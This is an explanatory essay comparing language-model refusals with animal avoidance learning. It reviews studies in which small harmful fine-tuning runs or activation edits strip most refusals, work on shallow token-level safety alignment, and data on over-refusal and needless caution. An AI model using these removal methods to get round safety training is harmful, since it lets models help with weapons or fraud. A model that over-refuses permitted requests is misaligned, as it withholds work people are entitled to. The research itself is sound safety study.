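# Easy removal of language-model refusals and the comparison with persistent avoidance

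## Why compare a model's refusals with an animal's avoidance?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, decline some requests. Their developers train them to do this, mostly so that they will not help with things like weapons or fraud. A reply that openly declines, such as "I can't help with that", is an explicit refusal. Psychologists have long studied a behavior in animals that looks rather similar. An avoidance response is a learned action that prevents an expected punishment. For example, a dog that has received shocks after a tone learns to avoid them by jumping a barrier when it hears the tone. The dog may keep jumping for many trials after the experimenter disconnects the shock.

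A tiny amount of further training can remove most of a model's explicit refusals, and removing one component of its internal activity can have much the same effect. This conflicts with some people's expectation that refusals will persist as an animal's avoidance does, because training penalised the model for complying. The comparison with animals may simply be wrong. Or the animal and model experiments may test different things, in which case easy removal shows less about how entrenched refusals are than it seems to.

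### How refusal gets into a model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. The result, called a base model, has little consistent tendency to refuse anything. Developers then turn it into an assistant in several further steps, any of which can introduce refusals.

In the simplest step, demonstration, the developer collects requests paired with good replies, some of them refusals, and trains the model to reproduce the replies. The second step uses preference comparisons. People or another model choose the better of two replies to the same request, and a separate reward model learns to predict those choices so that it can score new replies. In the third step, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes its own replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. When the scores come from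 human judgments, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI has combined demonstrations with reinforcement. In the company's older scheme, the reward depended on whether the model had refused correctly, given the apparent intent of the request. This made refusal sensitive to wording. Yuan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model two prompts asking for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but gave a one-sentence refusal to the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious.

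For GPT-5 the company changed the reward. A grader now gives each reply a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

OpenAI's formula multiplies a response's helpfulness score by its safety score. To use invented numbers, suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous request scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1, while a refusal with reasons and a safe alternative might reach 0.6. A bare refusal therefore avoids the worst outcome but earns little reward, whereas the dog at the barrier has nothing to gain beyond avoiding the shock.

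The removal experiments involve two more terms, fine-tuning and activations. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a comparatively small set of examples. It changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it computes. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. Researchers treat each list of activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so they can check whether refused and answered requests produce activations in different regions. They can also alter activations while the model runs, without any training.

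### Refusing the harmless

Much of the appeal of the animal comparison comes from over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request, which looks like a burned animal avoiding anything that resembles the stove. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on ordinary refusals. The model then declined to explain how to blow up a house, but it also declined to explain how to blow up a balloon and advised handling balloons with caution.

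Kim and Kim's experiment suggests a more mundane cause, the form of the refusals in the training data. These refusals mostly have two parts, a stock apology ("I'm sorry, but I can't...") and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim trained four base models on the same mix of general and safety examples, varying only the form of the safety replies. They then tested the models on two sets of harmless questions worded like harmful ones. Llama answered 39% and 41% of these questions when trained with the apology followed by the rationale. With the rationale alone it answered 71% and 60%, and when the rationale also named the specific harmful act, 80% and 72%. Keeping both parts but moving the apology from the first sentence to the last raised the original figures to 60% and 54%. Compliance with plainly harmful requests rose slightly in some conditions but stayed between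 2% and 6%.

The paper's interpretation is that training on the stock apology ties it to surface features of the request, such as the words "blow up", and discourages the model from using the request's meaning. The models were small, and another model did the grading, but the pattern held across all four. They learned only from demonstrations, without punishment. This matters for the comparison with animals because a response can evidently come to spread to harmless lookalikes, as a frightened animal's does, without any penalty.

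Leading models now over-refuse much less often, at least on their developers' tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers benign but sensitive requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model refused none of them without standing instructions and 0.34% with the instructions used on the claude.ai website. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 0.59% and 1.54%. These rates are not comparable with Kim and Kim's, whose questions were chosen to trip models up. The website's instructions also raised the share of harmful requests that Fable 5.1 handled safely, from 94.67% to 99.53%, so they made the model more cautious with both harmful and harmless requests without further training. Anthropic took these measurements without the separate classifiers that block some requests in the live product. Those classifiers also block some harmless requests, but the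 comparison excludes these blocks because the model did not learn them.

Overcaution includes over-refusal as well as needless warnings, hedging and evasive answers. In its assessment of Sonnet 5, Anthropic tracks what it calls "wet blanket" responses alongside faults such as flattery and invented facts. Anthropic also found that, on cybersecurity tasks, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also over-refused more. A model can make fewer explicit refusals without becoming less overcautious in other ways, which is one reason to keep the two terms separate.

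### The analogy as an argument

People seldom spell out the avoidance analogy, the claim that refusals trained by penalty persist as an animal's avoidance responses do. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. During training, complying with certain kinds of request brought a penalty.
2. Refusing avoided the penalty, so training strengthened refusal, and features of the request came to work as a warning signal.
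3. A model that always refuses such requests never complies with one, and so never learns that compliance has become safe.
4. Refusal should therefore persist after the penalty has gone, and should be hard to remove.

The first step is open to doubt for many models, as the balloon example suggests, but the argument depends mostly on the third. That step draws on a familiar explanation of persistent avoidance in animals. A dog that jumps the barrier every time never stays long enough to learn that the shock is off. Something similar can happen to a model in reinforcement learning, which scores only the replies the model writes. If the model refuses every time, no compliant reply is ever scored. Training on demonstrations is different because the trainer supplies the reply, whether or not the model would have written it.

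The word "persist" in the fourth step means something different for a chatbot than for a dog. A chatbot's refusals last from one day to the next because its weights normally stay fixed while people use it, whereas the dog keeps learning with every trial. We can therefore use the analogy to predict only what happens when training resumes or when someone intervenes on the model directly.

Language-model refusals appear less persistent than an animal's avoidance. Experimenters have found that a short fine-tuning run can substantially weaken refusal, and that removing a single component makes most of it disappear. Neither result would be expected if refusal were an entrenched avoidance response. This challenge is serious, but it counts against the analogy only if fine-tuning and direct intervention put the model through something comparable to what an animal goes through when the shock it learned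 to avoid stops.

Writers who borrow from psychology here have mostly been looser than this. Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, starts from learned helplessness, the finding that animals exposed to shocks they cannot control later stop trying to escape shocks they could control. In a single conversation of 86 turns, a chat model readily analysed outside companies but kept declining comparable tasks about its own provider. Lee calls this "learned incapacity" and sums it up in a formula in which the propensity to refuse rises with the gap between "alignment pressure" $A$ and "competence" $C$:

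$$P_{\text{refuse}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(A - C)}}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how sharply refusal responds to the gap. Lee has no independent measure of $A$ or $C$ and infers them from the conversation, including the pattern of replies they are supposed to summarise, so the formula redescribes the refusals and cannot predict them. Lee acknowledges this and makes no claim about causes or other models. The borrowed concept of helplessness also fits poorly, because helplessness comes from outcomes that do not depend on what the animal does. Avoidance is the closer parallel, since the outcome in refusal training depends on what the model does.

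Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) raise a different worry, about character, in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training its models to describe the values it wants them to have. They warn that following a narrow cautious rule even against a person's interest might generalise into being an entity that "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs of the person". Like the avoidance analogy, this treats caution as self-protection. But it concerns how far a lesson spreads and does not address how hard the lesson would be to undo.

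### Shards, juice and prohibitions

The most developed related theory is shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 to explain how people come to have values. A shard is a tendency strengthened by past reinforcement and triggered by certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, so the brain credits the thoughts that led to it, such as telling a joke, and those thoughts become more likely in similar situations. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), extends the idea to artificial networks. The simplest shard there is a reflex-like circuit that responds to one kind of input with a fixed routine, and larger shards form as such circuits link up. Udell writes that the attempt "is probably not going to pan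 out".

Turner's theory is built on reinforcement, but in *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions*, Turner argued for nearly the opposite of the avoidance analogy. In Turner's example, developers put an AI in realistic scenarios where it could kill people, and penalise it whenever it does. Even if the AI acquires a strong, widely triggered tendency of the form "if about to kill someone, don't", Turner thinks the situation is fragile.

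The reason for the comparison is a contrast with how a baby learns to seek juice. The baby first learns to drink juice that is in front of her. Later she happens to turn towards some nearby juice and drinks it, which reinforces turning. Later still she wanders across a room, ends up near juice and drinks it, which reinforces crossing rooms towards juice. Each success extends the tendency to situations further from the reward, until it influences her planning. This tendency, the juice shard, keeps bringing about the situations that strengthen it, which Turner calls chaining into itself.

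A prohibition can't chain into itself in this way. When the AI holds back from killing, the outcome may be better than it predicted, which may strengthen the prohibition a little, but holding back does not lead to further occasions for holding back. Turner therefore expects the prohibition to remain "stubby" and primitive, and to play no part as the agent's other tendencies determine what sort of agent it becomes. The prohibition will often obstruct those tendencies. A plan to delete it would probably fail, because the agent would foresee that the plan leads to killing, and this would trigger the prohibition. But a plan in which killing is never a salient feature would not trigger it. Turner advises training in a wish to protect or help people, which can chain into itself as the taste for juice does. The post presents all this as guesses and intuitions.

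The replies questioned the contrast between positive and negative. A commenter, tailcalled, proposed that what matters is "policy-caused variance", meaning how much the outcome varies with the agent's choices. An agent near some juice gets a reward if it walks over and none if it stays put, so it can learn from the difference. Most agents can stay so far from killing anyone that the outcome is the same whatever they do. But the same can be true of juice. Someone who always carries a full dispenser gets juice whatever they do, and someone in a desert gets none, so reinforcement doesn't teach either of them to seek it.

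Another commenter compared seeking juice with avoiding mouldy food, which can take planning, such as throwing things out, shopping and cooking. On this view, a prohibition usually stays simple because so many situations are acceptable that it takes little skill to stay within them. In a world where it was very easy to kill people by accident, "don't kill" might become as elaborate as any positive value. Turner agreed that it would become more sophisticated there, but thought some difference would remain because the danger would come from the world and not from the prohibition's own influence on behavior. Turner could not say exactly what the difference was. After reading tailcalled, the commenter thought variance was probably the more basic explanation, and that seems right.

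It also makes the connection with refusals exact. Suppose a model complies with some request with probability $p$ and otherwise refuses, and that complying earns reward $R_c$ and refusing $R_r$. The variance in reward that comes from the model's own choice is

$$p(1-p)(R_c - R_r)^2$$

At $p = 1/2$ this is a quarter of the squared gap between the two rewards. At $p = 1/1000$ it is about a thousandth, and at $p = 0$ it is zero, however large the gap. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the average push on the model's tendency to comply contains the same factor $p(1-p)$. A refusal that has become automatic therefore receives almost no further strengthening, much as Turner expected. But if the developers now reverse the rewards to favor complying, the push towards compliance is just as close to zero, because the model almost never complies. This is the same as the third step of the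 avoidance analogy. A primitive tendency can still be stuck if only reinforcement of the model's own choices acts on it.

So shard theory does not simply predict entrenched refusal, and Turner's version leans toward predicting fragile refusal. Easy removal is not clear support for Turner either, because his argument concerns an agent that gets around the prohibition in pursuit of its other aims, whereas in the removal experiments a person changes the model from outside. It is also unclear how much chaining happens in a chatbot. Udell notes that in supervised learning a model's outputs have no effect on what it sees next. The same is true of much refusal training, where the next request comes from a list regardless of the model's last response. Under those conditions neither the prohibition nor the juice shard can chain into itself, and a stock apology triggered by the words "blow up" looks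 much like the reflex that Udell describes as the simplest kind of shard.

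## When does learned avoidance persist, and what ends it?

Whether an avoidance response counts as persistent depends on what the experimenter does after the original punishment stops. In ordinary extinction, the animal remains free to respond. In response prevention, the experimenter blocks the response, so the animal meets the warning signal and finds that no punishment follows. A harsher method is to punish the response itself. Results also depend on when the experimenter counts the response as gone. In a review of research on punishment, Church (1963) notes that one experimenter required a single trial on which the animal failed to respond within 10 seconds. Another laboratory required ten failures in a row, each lasting 120 seconds, so an animal could easily meet the first criterion without meeting the second.

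### The dogs that kept jumping

The best-known evidence of persistent avoidance is an experiment published in 1953 by Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne. They put dogs in a shuttle box, a cage with a barrier between two compartments. A signal came on, and a dog that did not jump the barrier in time received a strong electric shock. Once the dogs were jumping reliably, the experimenters disconnected the shock but kept giving the signal. According to Melzack (1954), in *The Effects of Early Experience on the Emotional Responses to Pain*, the jumping continued unchanged for all 200 test trials. The test ended there, so the jumping might have continued longer.

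The experimenters then punished jumping at the signal with a three-second shock and gave no shock if the dog stayed put. By Church's count, two of the six dogs that had first gone through 10 trials of ordinary extinction stopped jumping within 100 punished trials, compared with one of the seven that had gone through 200. The dogs that kept jumping did so faster and more vigorously than before, and the noises they made before jumping suggested that they expected the shock.

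A larger experiment by Brush, with 25 dogs in each group, found the same pattern. Punishment stopped the jumping in 73% of the dogs that had gone through 10 trials of ordinary extinction but in only 36% of those that had gone through 200. The extra trials without shock were also extra practice at jumping, and they seem to have made the response harder to remove. Even so, punishing the jump got rid of it more efficiently than ordinary extinction did.

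The 1953 team also tried response prevention, using a glass barrier to stop the dogs from jumping. It is unclear how well this worked. *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* (Vervliet and Indekeu, 2015) reports that it led to extinction "only in 7 out of 9 dogs". "Only" is an odd word for such a large share, so seven may be the number that kept jumping. Either way, blocking the jump did not work on every dog.

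Punishing an avoidance response can prolong it or end it sooner than ordinary extinction does. In one experiment that Church describes, six rats received a shock only if they ran, and four of them kept running for all 250 trials. On trial 80, the punished rats took an average of 1 second to respond, while rats in ordinary extinction took 28 seconds. But in three other studies of rats, punishment ended avoidance sooner than ordinary extinction did.

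An experiment by Carlsmith helps explain why punishment can backfire. Carlsmith trained some rats to run to avoid a shock and others to run to avoid a loud horn, then punished the running with either the same stimulus or the other one. Rats kept running much longer when the punishment was the one they had originally learned to avoid. Church interprets this to mean that the familiar punishment recreates the conditions of training, so the animal does what it learned to do then. Carlsmith had no unpunished group, so the experiment does not show whether the familiar punishment prolonged running or just did not shorten it as much as the unfamiliar one did.

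### Fear, relief and the missing shock

It is not obvious why the dog keeps jumping. After a successful jump no shock comes, and *Safety out of control*, a review of dopamine's role in defensive behavior, points out that the absence of a shock is normal. Early learning theorists struggled to see how a non-event could reinforce the jumping.

The psychologist O. H. Mowrer proposed in his two-factor theory that the animal first learns to fear the signal because shocks have followed it. The animal then learns that jumping gets it away from the signal, and the relief from fear reinforces the jump. According to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, these basic ideas still guide research on avoidance.

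*Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes a result that fits the theory well. Rodents first received unavoidable shocks about 10 seconds after a light came on. The experimenters then let the animals escape to a safe side and switched off the shocks at the same time. Over the next 20 trials the animals escaped faster and faster, even though slow escapes no longer led to shocks. The avoidance eventually decayed, and after 270 trials the animals were staying past the time when the shock used to arrive.

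Reinforcement learning offers a way to make the theory precise. *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* discusses models with two parts, a critic that learns how good or bad each situation is and an actor that learns which response to choose. In a common version, both learn from the same error signal:

$$\delta = r + V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the critic's value for the situation before the response, $V(s')$ is its value for the situation afterwards, and $r$ is any immediate reward or cost. A positive $\delta$ means that things went better than predicted, so it strengthens the response. To use invented numbers, suppose a shock is worth −10 and jumping costs 1 in effort. After conditioning, the signal has a value of −10 and the safe side a value of 0. The first jump gives

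$$\delta = -1 + 0 - (-10) = 9$$

So the preference for jumping grows much stronger even though nothing good has happened. The same error also raises the value of the signal. With repeated jumps, that value climbs from −10 towards −1 and $\delta$ shrinks towards zero. By then the critic predicts little harm when the signal comes on, but the actor still prefers jumping because nothing has weakened that preference. The last moments before the shock was due still have a value near −10, since an animal that jumps early never reaches them.

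The actor-critic version helps with an old objection. If relief from fear reinforced the jump, the dogs' bodily signs of fear should have come before it. Melzack notes that within about ten trials after training the signs came too late for that, and that most of the dogs kept jumping long after the signs had disappeared. In earlier experiments, animals still learned to avoid when the nerves that carry signals of bodily arousal were blocked. Melzack concluded that relief from fear is only part of the explanation. The review *Avoidance learning* treats the 1953 dog results as one of the strongest criticisms of two-factor theory. The criticism counts more against the claim that fear must drive every jump than against the claim that fear was needed to establish the jump, because in the actor-critic version a well-learned jump can outlast the fear.

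The simpler explanation that the avoidance analogy borrows doesn't mention fear: a dog that always jumps never finds out that the shock is off. In terms of probability,

$$P(\text{no shock} \mid \text{jump, shock on}) = P(\text{no shock} \mid \text{jump, shock off}) = 1$$

Because the two probabilities are equal, a successful jump gives the dog no evidence about whether the shock is still on. If the dog has a 1 in 200 chance of staying put on each trial, there is a 37% chance that it will jump on all of the first 200 trials and not find out. On this account, avoidance persists because the animal lacks evidence, and an animal that was made to stay put should soon stop avoiding.

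### Making the animal stay

Response prevention blocks the avoidance response, so the animal can learn that a shock no longer follows the warning signal. *A synaptic mechanism for encoding the learned value of action-derived safety* describes a recent version with mice. After five days of avoidance training, the experimenters used a clear divider to confine each mouse to one side of the box and presented the warning signal 15 times without a shock. On later days, they removed the divider and presented the signal 30 times a day, again without shocks.

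This kind of treatment helps, but less than the shortage-of-evidence account predicts. Vervliet and Indekeu summarize the older research as showing that response prevention made rats give up avoidance sooner, but never immediately. They tested whether the same is true of people in two experiments with 20 participants each. Participants saw a picture of an office in which a lamp turned blue before an uncomfortable shock to the forearm, or yellow when no shock was coming. During 8 blue trials, they could cancel the shock by clicking a red button. The next 8 or 12 blue trials had no shocks, and the experimenters prevented clicking by removing the button or, in the second experiment, by asking participants not to use it.

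When the button became available again for four trials, participants went back to clicking it when the lamp turned blue. They clicked less than before, and the drop was larger in the second experiment, where the button had stayed on the screen. As the actor-critic arithmetic suggests, their ratings of danger fell while they could click, jumped when they no longer could, and then gradually declined.

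These results are weaker evidence of entrenched avoidance than they sound. The participants still rated the blue lamp as more dangerous than the yellow one at the end of the blocked trials, so some of the fear remained. Clicking was also free. If someone thinks a shock has probability $p$ and would suffer harm $S$ from it, clicking is worth its cost $c$ whenever

$$pS > c$$

When $c$ is almost zero, even slight doubt is enough reason to avoid. People who clicked again may have done so only as a precaution. The study also had no comparison group without response prevention, so it can't show how much of the decline in clicking the treatment caused.

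Vervliet and Indekeu also describe an experiment with rats that is harder to explain in this way. When a signal warned of shock, hungry rats could press a lever for food or stand on a platform that protected them from the shock but was out of reach of the food. The experimenters then removed the platform and gave the signal without shocks until the rats no longer froze. When the platform was put back, the rats resumed a significant amount of avoidance, although this meant missing food. Perhaps they had learned only that the signal was harmless when there was no platform.

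### How much training, and in which animals?

Two later results from the platform task seem to conflict. *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* compared rats trained for 8 days with rats trained for 20. Both groups then had four days of response prevention, with a barrier blocking the platform. The groups froze equally at first, but freezing declined much less in the rats trained for 20 days. Those rats also pressed the lever less for food, even before the tone came on, which the researchers interpreted as a general state of anxiety, and they continued to avoid persistently. Longer training therefore made the rats harder to treat, even though response prevention gave them direct evidence that the tone was safe.

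*A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* (López-Moraga, Luyten and Beckers, 2024) started from a different idea, that being able to avoid shocks during training might make fear easier to extinguish later. The researchers paired each rat that could use the platform with a "yoked" rat that could not. The yoked rat received a shock only when its partner did, so both received the same number of shocks but only the partner had control over them. They ran three experiments, with about a dozen rats in each group. In the first they removed the platform during extinction, and in the other two they left it in place for the rats that had used it.

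The results did not clearly support this idea. The two groups lost their fear at about the same rate, although in the third experiment the avoiders' freezing declined faster. Avoidance dropped significantly after a single extinction session, even though the platform was still there, whereas the dogs jumped 200 times. The researchers suggest that this difference arose because a rat on the platform was missing out on food.

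Having to give up food may well matter, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the rats with 20 days of training were giving up food too. López-Moraga and colleagues' rats had only two days of avoidance training, and this is the obvious candidate for explaining the different results. But the experiments also differ in what they compare. One compares more with less avoidance training, and the other compares animals that could avoid with animals that couldn't. Together they suggest that when avoidance means giving up food, a long history of it can greatly obstruct extinction, while a brief one has little effect.

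How long avoidance persists also depends on the response learned. Solomon, in *Punishment*, a 1963 lecture to psychologists, compared jumping with lifting a paw, which is close to a reflex reaction to shock. Many dogs avoided shock reliably by jumping in a shuttle box after 5 to 15 training trials, whereas 30 dogs in another laboratory needed roughly 200 to 600 trials to learn to avoid it by lifting a paw. The responses that animals learned quickly were also slow to extinguish. When rats learned to lift a paw, each successful avoidance weakened the response, and it recovered only after more shocks.

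Some animals are also more prone to persistent avoidance than others. Most rats avoid poorly at the start of a session and improve as it goes on, a pattern known as warm-up. Wistar-Kyoto rats, a strain that researchers use as a model of vulnerability to anxiety, do not show it. During extinction they can stop avoiding within a session and then avoid again on the first trial of the next. An experimenter who looked only at the end of each session would therefore miss how little avoidance had changed at the start.

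### Rewarding something else

The dog at the barrier shows active avoidance, because it must act to prevent the shock. In passive avoidance, the animal prevents punishment by not doing something. In Solomon's example, a hungry rat has learned to run down an alley for food. When the experimenter removes the food and electrifies the alley, the rat learns to stay where it is. Penalizing a model for complying with a request is closer to passive avoidance, though a refusal is also a specific response that training can reward.

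Passive avoidance can be temporary or permanent. Solomon describes a range of outcomes as the shock gets stronger, from no suppression, through temporary and partial suppression, to a complete stop with no recovery. But even a mild punishment can have a very lasting effect if the animal has another way to get what it wants. Whiting and Mowrer rewarded rats for taking one route to food, then punished them for taking it. Once the rats had stopped, they opened a new route to food, and the rats never took the old one again. Solomon suspected that many experiments found only temporary effects from punishment because the animals had no other way to get food and had to risk the shock or go hungry.

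Rewarding an alternative can therefore make avoidance last longer if the animal can earn the reward while still avoiding. The rats with two routes could do this because taking the new route let them avoid the old one. The reward has the opposite effect when the animal must stop avoiding to get it, as in the platform task, where a rat has to leave the safe platform to reach the lever for food. The textbook chapter *Resistance to Extinction* cites experiments in which forcing animals to make competing responses sped up extinction.

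### What extinction leaves behind

Suppose the animal does eventually stop. It may have lost the old learning, or it may have learned something new that keeps the old learning from showing. Psychologists widely favor the second view of extinction, mainly because extinguished responses so often return without any retraining. They distinguish three kinds of return:

- **Spontaneous recovery** is a return after time has passed.
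- **Renewal** is a return after a change of surroundings, for example when an animal that underwent extinction in one cage meets the signal in another.
- **Reinstatement** is a return after the animal receives the original punishment again without the warning signal.

None of these reteaches the animal that the signal predicts a shock. If extinction had erased the original learning, a week's rest or a different cage could not bring it back. The usual explanation is that the animal has learned both that the signal means danger and that it means safety, and that the safety learning is more closely tied to the time and place in which it happened. The return of clicking in Vervliet and Indekeu's experiments fits this explanation. Participants did not fully carry over what they had learned without the button once they had it back, and the researchers thought that removing something so conspicuous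 might have contributed.

Recovery does not always happen. López-Moraga and colleagues ran reinstatement tests in two of their experiments and found no significant return of freezing in either, and in one of them freezing fell further. A failure to recover might mean that the old learning has gone or that the test was too weak to bring it out. Recovery is more informative because it shows that some of the original learning survived, although part of it could still have been lost.

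Solomon recognised the same problem with punishment. The psychologist Edward Thorndike had claimed that punishment does not weaken a habit directly but leads the animal to do something else. Solomon objected that Thorndike could not tell a weakened habit from one displaced by another response, because the animal stops responding in both cases. To distinguish suppression from erasure, an experimenter has to change the conditions and see whether the response returns.

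In the rat experiment where avoidance returned with the platform, the amount of avoidance correlated with activity in two brain regions, the prelimbic cortex and the ventral striatum. That correlation doesn't show that either region produces avoidance. An experimenter could find out more by temporarily inactivating a region, usually with a drug, and then presenting the signal. If the rat stopped avoiding and started again when the drug wore off, the region would be necessary for expressing avoidance, and the learning would have survived. But the rat would not have discovered that the shock was off, so the experiment would not show how readily it gives up avoidance when it gets that evidence.

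| Procedure | What the animal faces | What the procedure tests |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment withdrawn (ordinary extinction) | The signal no longer leads to punishment, and the animal can still avoid | Whether avoidance fades when the animal must discover the change through its own choices |
| Response blocked (response prevention) | The signal comes without punishment, and the animal cannot avoid | Whether evidence of safety reduces fear, and whether avoidance returns when the animal can avoid again |
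| Response punished | Avoiding now brings punishment, and not avoiding is safe | Whether a new penalty can overcome the old learning |
| Alternative rewarded | Another action brings a reward | Whether that action displaces avoidance or, if the two are compatible, helps it last |
| Brain region inactivated | The signal comes while the region is silent | Whether the animal needs that region to express avoidance at that moment |

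## How little fine-tuning removes refusal, and what does it leave behind?

Ten training examples can be enough to undo most of a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on small sets of harmful requests with compliant answers. They gave the models 330 new harmful requests covering 11 kinds of prohibited use, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5 Turbo got the worst rating on 1.8% of the requests before fine-tuning and on 88.8% after fine-tuning on ten examples, which cost less than 20 cents. Llama's rate rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to 80% with fifty.

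The developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to make these models safe. Ten examples can't have taught the models how to do all the harmful things they now helped with. The models must already have had most of the ability, so fine-tuning mainly changed whether they used it.

Training on harmless data also weakened refusal, though less. After one pass through a common collection of ordinary instructions and answers, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that received the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. With another collection it rose from 4.5% to 23.9%, and Llama's share rose from under 1% to between 12% and 19%. But *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) reports a case in which ordinary fine-tuning raised a model's refusal of harmful requests to 100% and its over-refusal from 2.8% to 15.6%. Microsoft researchers reported in February 2026 that reinforcement learning can also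 remove refusals with very little data.

GPT-4's ratings measure harmful answers, which are not quite the same as missing refusals. A model that stops saying "I can't help with that" but gives a useless or disapproving answer would still look safe by these ratings, even though a count of explicit refusals would suggest that its safety training had vanished. Later experiments used both measures, which sometimes disagreed.

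### Refusal in the first few words

Several of the same researchers later proposed an explanation for why refusal is so cheap to undo. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model produces one at a time, and at each position the model gives every possible next token a probability. The researchers took a set of harmful replies and compared a safety-trained model's probabilities with its base model's at each position $k$:

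$$D_k = \sum_t p_{\text{safe}}(t \mid x, y_{<k}) \log \frac{p_{\text{safe}}(t \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(t \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the harmful reply before position $k$, and $t$ runs over the possible next tokens. $D_k$ is zero where the two models make identical predictions. For both Llama and Google's Gemma, $D_k$ was much larger over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful reply is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would.

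The opening words of a reply strongly affect whether the rest is harmful, even in a model without safety training. Making the Llama base model start with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut its rate of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1%, and Gemma's base model went from 85.4% to 1%. Base models have learned from ordinary text that someone who begins by declining seldom goes on to help. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making a few opening words likely, and Llama-2-7B-Chat starts 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Fine-tuning can undo this by making those words unlikely again. During a harmful fine-tuning run on Llama, the model's predictions for the first few tokens changed most, and the rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within six updates to the weights.

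Both common ways of training refusal lead to this result. People who write demonstrations rarely start a harmful answer and then refuse, so the model sees few examples of stopping partway. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer, so there is rarely one to penalise. The lack of experience that keeps a dog jumping can also keep a model's refusal shallow.

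Refusal is shallow in what the model writes more than in what it computes. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations distinguish harmful from harmless replies more clearly as the reply gets longer, but this distinction was easy to detect only when the researchers inserted the markers that normally introduce the assistant's turn. Some training methods, such as the staged one in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), also make refusal less shallow by suppressing unsafe text much further into the reply.

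### Six models before and after

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (October 2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what fine-tuning leaves behind. They fine-tuned six open models from four families on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful examples, with three runs for each combination. They counted a reply as an explicit refusal if it was coherent and contained a phrase such as "I can't" or "I apologize" near the start. Separately, the classifier Llama-Guard rated each reply as safe or unsafe. The table gives the range over the three runs with 100 examples.

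| Model | Explicit refusals before | Explicit refusals after | Replies rated unsafe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92–96% | 0% | 94–98% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 99–100% | 1–6% | 89–94% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 99–100% | 0–2% | 89–95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97–99% | 0–1% | 92–98% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 91–93% | 0% | 87–96% |

Llama and Yi lost most of their refusals after five examples, while Tulu and the smaller OLMo model needed 25. The researchers left out a seventh model, Mistral-7B, because it refused less than a fifth of harmful requests to begin with. In 12 runs on three of the models, over-refusal, the share of harmless but harmful-sounding questions that a model refuses, also fell from 3.5% to zero.

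If refusal is a learned habit, these results show that a little contrary training stops models from expressing it, but not whether the habit is still there. The researchers used probes and activation patching to look for what remained inside the models.

### What the probes found

A linear probe turns a model's activations for a request into a single score:

$$s(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of activations. Lee and colleagues chose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that harmful requests tended to score above zero and harmless ones below. They fitted these probes on each intact model and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned version. They then measured how often a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where chance is 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

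The probes scored between 0.75 and 0.995 across 72 measurements (six models, four depths, three runs). Harmful requests tend to contain different words from harmless ones, so the researchers also tried a classifier that used only the words in the requests. It scored about 0.84, and the probes beat it in 67 of the 72 measurements. The activations of a model that no longer refuses therefore still separate most harmful requests from harmless ones.

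The researchers ran the same test on three base models that had never had safety training, this time fitting a new probe to each model. The base models scored 0.907 to 0.944, and their safety-trained versions scored 0.946 to 0.976. Nearly all of the separation was there before refusal training, so its survival is weak evidence that the refusal training survives. Similarly, showing that a dog can still hear the tone would be weak evidence that it still expects the shock.

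Fine-tuning also seems to have shifted each probe's scores by a roughly constant amount, which keeps the requests in the same order but puts many on the wrong side of zero. At the original cutoff, the probes classified no more than 60% of requests correctly in 49 of the 72 cases, when guessing would get half right. The later parts of the model may depend on a similar cutoff and stop producing refusals when the scores shift, but the experiment doesn't test this. Moving the probe's cutoff made it more accurate in many cases, but doesn't make the model refuse.

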